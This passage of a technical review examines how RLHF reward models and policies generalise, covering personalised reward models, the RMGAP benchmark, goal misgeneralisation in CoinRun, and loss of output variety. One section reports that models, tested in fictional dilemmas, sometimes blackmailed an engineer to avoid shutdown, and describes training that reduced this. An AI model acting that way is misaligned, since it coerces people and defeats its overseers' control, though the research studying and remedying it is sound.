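Barreto and colleagues tested the method on about 61,000 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, with simulated people. They defined 13 measurable properties of an answer, such as its length, its share of adverbs and how many words it repeated from the prompt. Each simulated person liked or disliked each property, which gives 8,192 possible people. The reward model had 2 billion parameters and wasn't told about the 13 properties. It learned 32 features of its own from 60 simulated annotators, then adapted to 500 new people:

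| Comparisons from the new person | Accuracy for that person |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

Most of the gain came from the first 30 comparisons, which a real user could make in one sitting. In best-of-n, the adapted reward model also picked better answers for these people than an ordinary one did, and its advantage grew as n rose to 40.

As a simpler alternative, the researchers took an ordinary reward model, trained without distinguishing between annotators, and refitted its last layer to ten comparisons from each new person. It did no better than it had without adaptation, apparently because pooling the comparisons had produced features that did not help distinguish between people. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two large language models of the time, did no better than chance when given the same number of examples in the prompt. However,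 the simulated tastes were strange (one property was the proportion of vowels), and a language model might do better with real people's preferences.

Accuracy for new people rose as the researchers increased the number of annotators from 20 to 100. They kept training per annotator about the same, so total training also rose, and the experiment doesn't test the advice to spread a fixed budget over more people. In another test, the annotators' tastes were distributed differently from the new users'. Both kinds of reward model got worse, but the ordinary one declined much more.

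No individual people took part in these experiments. The closest test used eight or ten existing reward models as simulated users, on pairs where at least three of them disagreed with the majority. After 50 comparisons from a left-out simulated user, the method matched or beat the ordinary reward model in most cases. Each simulated user had learned an average over many people, so these users probably disagree less than individuals do.

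### Examples supplied with the input

Fitting new weights for each person takes little compute but is still a separate training step. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) tried to avoid this step in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*. Their network receives a few of a person's comparisons followed by a new pair, and predicts that person's choice. It trains beforehand on comparisons from many people, and its weights do not change for a new person.

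They argue that choices alone aren't enough for this. In the simple network they analyse, a person's examples reduce to an average, which a fixed multiplier then converts into weights. Suppose there is one feature, and the answers in every pair differ by 1 on it. Each choice counts as +1 if the person picks the answer with more of the feature and −1 otherwise. Someone with a weight of 1 picks that answer 73% of the time, for an average of 0.46. Someone with a weight of 4 picks it 98% of the time, for an average of 0.96. The average only about doubles, so a multiplier that is right for a weight of 1 would give 2.1 for the weight of 4. With several features, such errors can distort their relative importance and lead to wrong predictions.

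Choices alone contain the information needed for adaptation, because people who care more choose more consistently. If people follow the Bradley–Terry formula, logistic regression can recover the weight of 4 from enough comparisons. Sun and colleagues therefore go too far in calling adaptation from choices alone "fundamentally impossible". Their proof covers a one-layer network with a simplified form of attention, and the obstacle is the fixed multiplier.

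Their remedy is to record how long each choice takes, since people decide faster when they have a strong preference. In a standard model of decision-making, evidence drifts toward one option at a speed set by the difference in reward, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold. In suitable units, this gives

difference in reward = average choice / (2 × average response time).

For a difference of 2, the average choice is 0.76, the average time is 0.19, and the formula returns 2. The proof uses averages over many people with identical preferences, a group that a developer would rarely have.

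The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on simulated people and on real choices between foods. Some of the people it was tested on had preferences unlike those in training:

| Test | Choices only | Choices and response times |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated people, familiar preferences | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| Simulated people, unfamiliar preferences | 69.4% | 87.5% |
| Food choices, familiar people | 67.5% | 71.0% |
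| Food choices, new people | 63.1% | 70.5% |

The food results use 16 example choices. With only four, response times raised accuracy for new people from 58.1% to 60.5%. The simulated gain is large, but the simulation generated response times from the same model of decision-making that the method assumes. The food data is a fairer test, though it had only 42 participants. The food task was also easier than predicting someone's taste from nothing, because the inputs included each participant's own ratings of the foods.

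Neither experiment involved comparing answers from a chat assistant. Reading two long answers takes much longer than looking at pictures of snacks, and response times would depend on the answers' length and the person's reading speed as well as the strength of the preference. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be hard to measure reliably and suggest looking for other signals. An obvious candidate is to ask people how much better the chosen answer is, as Meta did for Llama 2.

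### RMGAP

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested whether existing reward models change their verdict when a request calls for a different kind of answer. They built each of the benchmark's 1,097 items in four steps:

1. Take a prompt from a public dataset on chat, writing, reasoning or safety.
2. Have language models write four answers in clearly different styles, which vary in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure.
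3. Write four new prompts, each describing a situation that only one of the answers suits.
4. Paraphrase each new prompt twice, giving 12 prompts per item.

In one item, a person drafting legal documents wants a precise definition of armed robbery, while someone running a safety workshop for teenagers wants a chatty explanation with examples. Language models checked the quality of every item, and people inspected a fifth of them.

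Each answer is the right one for a quarter of the prompts. A reward model that ignores the situation and always favours the same answer, for example because of its general quality, therefore scores exactly 25%, the same as random guessing.

Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models, counting different ways of prompting the same language model separately. Qwen3-235B, a large language model that they asked to rank four answers, did best at picking the right one, at 49.27%. An 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 49.16% on the same test and did best at choosing between two answers, at 69.97%, where chance is 50%. Some models scored well below chance, which is 25%, on the four-way test. The lowest, at 9.6%, was a small language model that rated each answer separately from 1 to 10, and ties for first place counted as failures.

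The two best models differed much more in consistency. Skywork-Reward-V2 ranked the four answers in the same order for all three phrasings of a request 58% of the time, and Qwen3-235B only 16%.

### Missing information or failed generalisation

A reward model can score low because it lacks information about the user or because it fails to use the information it has. In the example with brief and long answers, nothing in the request shows which group the user belongs to, so the best possible accuracy is 60%. That limit comes from missing information rather than poor generalisation, and the way to raise it is to find out more about the user.

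In RMGAP, the prompt should contain most of the information a reward model needs to rank the responses. A model that chooses the chatty explanation for a legal document had enough information to choose better. The inconsistent rankings support this reading, since paraphrases of a request contain nearly the same information, and a model that used it properly would seldom change its ranking.

Some of the gap between 49% and 100% may come from the prompts, which describe situations without naming the styles outright, so some may suit more than one answer. Zhou and Li don't report how often people pick the intended answer, so the highest realistic score is unknown. Language models wrote the prompts and the answers, and one person could have both the lawyer's and the workshop leader's needs on different days. The benchmark therefore measures how well reward models respond to stated needs, not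 how well they predict the preferences of different people.

The reward-features experiment falls between these two cases. Ten comparisons from each new person contained useful information about that person, but the ordinary reward model could not use this information because it had already been trained on pooled comparisons.

Developers can separate these causes by testing the same reward model first with the request alone, then with a sentence stating what the user likes, and then with some of the user's past choices. If accuracy rises sharply when the preference is stated, the model lacked information. If accuracy barely changes, but people given the same sentence choose correctly, the model needs different training, and collecting more details about its users won't help.

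## Trained policies facing unfamiliar tasks

A policy can fail on a new task even if its reward was correct throughout training. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward on the training tasks, but several different strategies may have earned it equally well, and these can lead to different actions on a new task. The policy usually receives no reward signal there, so nothing corrects its mistakes.

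### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple platform game in which the player dodges monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on many computer-generated levels that all had the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The coin was worth 10 points and nothing else earned any. The reward came from the game itself, so the experiment used no human feedback or reward model.

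The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the agents could reach. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. During training, "get the coin" and "run to the right" had earned the same reward, and running to the right was apparently easier to learn.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. To tell the two apart formally, they compare the probability of the agent's path if it were pursuing some goal with the probability of that path under an arbitrary rule with no goal. In a small grid world, they calculated a 99.99% probability that an agent that walked to the goal's former location was pursuing a goal, compared with 7% for an agent that got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation needs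 a list of possible goals and quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

A game score can hide the problem, because an agent running to the right will often hit the coin by accident. In a later experiment with the same design, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59% of the test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The difference could easily come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

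When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for the coin much more often, and more random placement helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level also collected coins elsewhere. A maze game needed more variety. The agent had to find a piece of cheese that was originally always in the top right corner. When the researchers spread the cheese over a region around the corner, the agent kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large.

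The CoinRun agents also had a second network, the critic, which predicts future reward and guides the policy's training. The policy and the critic learned different wrong goals, although both were trained on the same correct reward. The critic's predictions were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic predicted the most reward just in front of the wall, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there.

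People's comparisons of clips from these levels would have been just as ambiguous, since every clip of the agent getting the coin would also show it reaching the wall. Even a reward model that scored the coin correctly everywhere wouldn't help a trained policy, because the policy doesn't use the reward model after training. The policy would have to train further on levels with the coin elsewhere, which wouldn't require new human feedback if the reward model generalised to those levels.

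### Imitation, selection and reinforcement learning

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of getting answers from LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The first used a policy trained only to imitate example answers. The second applied best-of-16 to that policy. The third trained the same policy further on the reward model's scores, using PPO with a KL penalty.

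The experiments covered two tasks, summarising and following instructions. The summarising policies learned from the Reddit posts and human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected, and the shifted test again used news articles. The instruction-following policies came from AlpacaFarm, an earlier project, and had two shifted tests. One was AlpacaEval, which draws on a variety of public datasets. The other was a new set of instructions with several steps, such as sorting five emotions into two categories and then explaining the choice. GPT-4 compared every answer with a reference answer.

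| Test | Best to worst | Drop from familiar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts (familiar) | Best-of-16, reinforcement learning, imitation | – |
| News articles | Best-of-16, reinforcement learning, imitation | Similar for all three |
| AlpacaFarm instructions (familiar) | Reinforcement learning, best-of-16, imitation | – |
| AlpacaEval | Reinforcement learning, best-of-16, imitation | Similar for all three |
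| Instructions with several steps | Reinforcement learning, best-of-16, imitation | Much smaller for reinforcement learning |

Reinforcement learning beat imitation on every unfamiliar test, but it had also been better on the familiar ones. Its performance dropped clearly less than imitation's on only one of the three unfamiliar tests. When GPT-4 compared the policies' answers directly, reinforcement learning and best-of-16 also extended their lead over imitation by about 3.5 percentage points on AlpacaEval. The paper's abstract states that RLHF generalises better than imitation, particularly for larger shifts, but its conclusion describes the results as mixed after allowing for performance on familiar inputs.

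Reinforcement learning may do better on instructions with several steps because it also trains a policy on its own attempts, including bad ones, while imitation trains it only on text that someone else wrote. Kirk and colleagues mention a similar result from other areas of reinforcement learning, but they didn't test this explanation. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 preferred longer answers, which the policies trained with reinforcement learning tended to write.

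The summarising results also suggest that the policy, not the reward model, limited performance on news. The reward model's preference accuracy fell only from 75.8% on Reddit to 71.6% on news, where people also agree with each other less. Best-of-16 lost about as much quality as imitation did, and it should have lost more if the reward model had become much worse at choosing. The reward model probably chose about as well as before, but from 16 worse summaries.

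The judge is a weak point. GPT-4 agreed with earlier human comparisons about as often as two people agree with each other, but Kirk and colleagues also asked people to judge a small sample of the new summaries, with 25 posts or articles for each test. These are the shares of summaries that beat the reference:

| Policy | Reddit, GPT-4 | Reddit, people | News, GPT-4 | News, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
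| Reinforcement learning | 40% | 48% | 24% | 30% |
| Imitation | 40% | 40% | 8% | 30% |

On 25 news articles, GPT-4 preferred the summary from reinforcement learning to the reference six times and the summary from imitation twice, while people saw no difference between the two policies. Neither result is reliable with so few articles. In the ratings that Stiennon and colleagues collected, people did clearly favour news summaries from a policy trained on feedback.

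Kirk and colleagues ran further tests with OPT, an older family of language models, in five sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. They trained these on one part of the Reddit data and tested them on the rest, for example training on short posts and testing on long ones, or training on posts about relationships and testing on other subjects. At the largest size, the methods ranked in the same order as for LLaMA's summaries. Among policies trained with reinforcement learning, larger ones also lost less performance on the unfamiliar posts. Best-of-n didn't help the smallest models, because reward models of that size were no more accurate than chance. A separate reward model scored the results, but it was trained on the same dataset of comparisons, so it may have shared some of the biases of the models it scored.

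### The loss of variety

Reinforcement learning made the policies' answers much more alike. Kirk and colleagues drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and measured how much they differed in wording (the share of distinct word sequences) and in meaning (the average distance between numerical representations of the texts). A third measure counts how often sentences contradict each other and subtracts for how often one implies another. To see whether a policy writes the same kind of text whatever the input, they also compared summaries of different posts. Higher scores mean more variety. The scores for the largest OPT model are:

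| Measure | Same post, reinforcement learning | Same post, imitation | Different posts, reinforcement learning | Different posts, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.07 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Meaning | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Contradiction | −1.54 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The 16 summaries of one post were evidently nearly identical. Across different posts, this model lost no variety. The smallest OPT model lost some, scoring 0.63 for variety of meaning against 0.73 for imitation, and LLaMA lost a little. Kirk and colleagues take the loss across inputs as evidence of "mode collapse", a tendency to write in one style whatever the request. The evidence for near-identical answers to one request is much stronger than the evidence for mode collapse across inputs.

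A stronger KL penalty should in theory preserve variety, since it keeps the policy closer to its varied starting point. The researchers tried penalty strengths (β) from 0.01 to 1 on LLaMA, and the stronger penalties generally made the summaries worse and less varied. The researchers don't explain this. A strong enough penalty would leave the best policy identical to the starting one, so the cause is probably in how PPO trained the policy.

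Someone who needs only one good summary loses nothing if the policy would have written the same one 16 times. But this lack of variety makes further comparisons less informative, which is why Bai and colleagues showed crowdworkers several versions of their assistant at once. Best-of-n sampling also gains little if all n answers are alike, and in that case Kirk and colleagues suggest sampling from a policy trained by imitation.

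### InstructGPT in other languages and on code

Ouyang and colleagues reported an early, often-cited sign that a policy trained on feedback could generalise widely. More than 96% of InstructGPT's training prompts were in English, and few involved code, yet the model often followed instructions in other languages and answered questions about code. GPT-3, the model it started from, needed more careful prompting to do the same.

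The evidence was a handful of examples. One was a French prompt for a story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. Another was a question about the purpose of a list in a short program, and InstructGPT's answer was more useful than GPT-3's but not quite right. The researchers said they had picked the prompts to illustrate the behaviour but had not picked the outputs. They also noted that InstructGPT sometimes replied in English to a request in another language.

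These examples show that such transfer can happen, but not how often. They also don't show that reinforcement learning caused it, since InstructGPT was also trained to imitate example answers, and a few of its training prompts were in other languages. GPT-3 had already learned a good deal of French and Python in pretraining. The feedback probably trained the model to follow instructions, which it can do in any language it can process. Robot policies pretrained on related tasks depend on existing skills in much the same way.

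### From conversation to the use of tools

By 2025, developers were using chat assistants as agents that send emails and run programs, tasks that the assistants' training on human feedback had hardly covered. Anthropic tested its own and other companies' models in fictional dilemmas, such as one where an agent could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Models from several companies sometimes blackmailed the engineer.

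Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for the cause in Claude 4, Anthropic's main family of models at the time. Nearly all of its training in helpful and harmless behaviour had used ordinary conversations without tools, which had been enough for a chat assistant but apparently not for an agent. The researchers concluded that where this training had gaps, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including stories about rebellious AI. The model behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

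They tried several remedies, and only one of those in the table used reinforcement learning:

| Training | Reinforcement learning? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas like the test, with answers that avoid the bad action | No | Bad actions fell from 22% to 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with answers that also reason about ethics | No | Fell from 22% to about 3% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | No | Fell from 22% to almost zero |
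| Documents about Claude's constitution, and stories about well-behaved AI | No | Blackmail fell from 65% to 19% |
| Harmful requests in chat, with tools added that the task didn't need | Yes | Fell somewhat faster during training |

The first three results are averages over three dilemmas, while the fourth covers only blackmail, so the sizes of the reductions aren't directly comparable. The constitution is Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave and why.

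Training on dilemmas like those in the test worked well on the test, especially with better training answers and more data, but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than later models that hadn't been trained on such dilemmas.

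The advice data was much less like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it. Yet 3 million tokens of it worked as well as about 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the model trained on it did best on the overall audit. The quality of the answers mattered most. Another Claude model had rewritten each answer to fit the constitution better, and without this step the rate of bad actions was 19%.

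In one version of the experiment, Kutasov and colleagues used the preference model from their RLHF training to select the example answers. This worked even less well than the selection that had reduced bad actions to 15%. They think the preference model, like Claude itself, was poor at recognising appropriate behaviour in these unfamiliar situations. More reinforcement learning against that model might therefore not have helped.

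The researchers also tested whether the other remedies last through reinforcement learning. They prepared four versions of a smaller model, three of which had trained on documents about the constitution, and gave all four the same reinforcement learning for harmlessness. The three versions trained on the documents kept their advantage. The researchers also report that using their dilemmas in reinforcement learning, with suitable rewards, had similar effects to imitation.

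This is good evidence that some training carries over to distant situations, but most of it concerns training on imitation and documents rather than human feedback. Kutasov and colleagues tested mainly Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, on a limited set of scenarios.

In another experiment at Anthropic, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended behaviour before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could then generalise to different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. As in CoinRun, the alignment training was consistent with more than one goal, and something outside that training determined which one the model learned.

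In December, Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training as a whole "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This general judgement covers a mixture of methods, so it doesn't contradict the successes that Kutasov and colleagues reported in May. Lindsey also notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. That will make it harder to tell from a policy's text whether it has learned the intended goal or one that merely fitted the training tasks.

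### Giving more weight to the hardest examples

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a policy can do well overall while failing on rare kinds of request. If those requests become common in use, its overall performance falls. Distributionally robust training instead minimises the loss under the worst mixture of examples within a chosen distance of the training data. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) applies this method to reward models, PPO and DPO.

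A setting ρ between 0 and 1 limits how much weight can move between examples. Suppose a batch has ten comparisons with a weight of 0.1 each, and ρ is 0.2. The worst mixture moves all the weight from the two comparisons with the lowest loss to the one with the highest, raising its weight to 0.3. The program makes one training step with these weights and repeats the process on the next batch. With ρ at 1, the comparison with the highest loss gets all the weight, which is risky because its loss may be high only because someone labelled it wrongly.

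For PPO, the method gives more weight to prompts on which the policy currently gets a low reward after the KL penalty. This is questionable because rewards for different prompts aren't comparable, so the method may give a prompt extra weight needlessly.

Mandal and colleagues trained Gemma, a language model with 2 billion parameters, on a large public collection of comparisons. They tested the policies on held-out comparisons from the same collection and on two other datasets:

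| Training | ρ | Familiar data | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | – | 59.8 | 66.9 | 59.9 |
| Robust PPO | 0.1 | 59.8 | 68.1 | 61.6 |
| Robust PPO | 0.2 | 59.6 | 66.2 | 59.5 |
| Ordinary DPO | – | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| Robust DPO | 0.4 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| Robust DPO | 0.8 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 |
| Robust DPO | 1.0 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

The best settings gained between one and three points on the unfamiliar data. But the best value of ρ differed between methods and datasets, and a developer wouldn't have the unfamiliar data to choose it with. Robust PPO with ρ at 0.2 did slightly worse than ordinary PPO on all three tests. DPO also gained on the familiar data, so not all of its improvement was better generalisation. (The PPO policies trained on only 5,000 examples and the DPO policies on 400,000, so the table is not a fair contest between the two.)

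For reward models, the best setting raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard benchmark, from 72.3% to 72.9%, which is within the margin of error. Accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.4% on reasoning but fell from 45.0% to 42.5% on difficult chat. Average accuracy fell to 46.4% when ρ was set to 1.

The largest reported gain was on RewardBench's reasoning section, where robust PPO scored 55.9% and ordinary PPO 45.9%. The test was whether the policy gave a higher probability to the better of two answers, so it didn't measure what the policy would write. One of the section's seven parts makes up half the score. Accuracy on that part rose from 14.1% to 38.3%, which is still below chance, and accuracy fell on each of the other six. These figures also come from a single run, so they are weak evidence that robust PPO improves reasoning.

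Robust training can only reweight examples that developers already have. If 2% of CoinRun's training levels had the coin in a random place, and the agent did worst on those levels, a ρ of 0.1 could raise their share of the weight to 12%. If every level had the coin at the right-hand end, reweighting could not teach the agent to distinguish the coin from the wall, and developers would have to build new levels.
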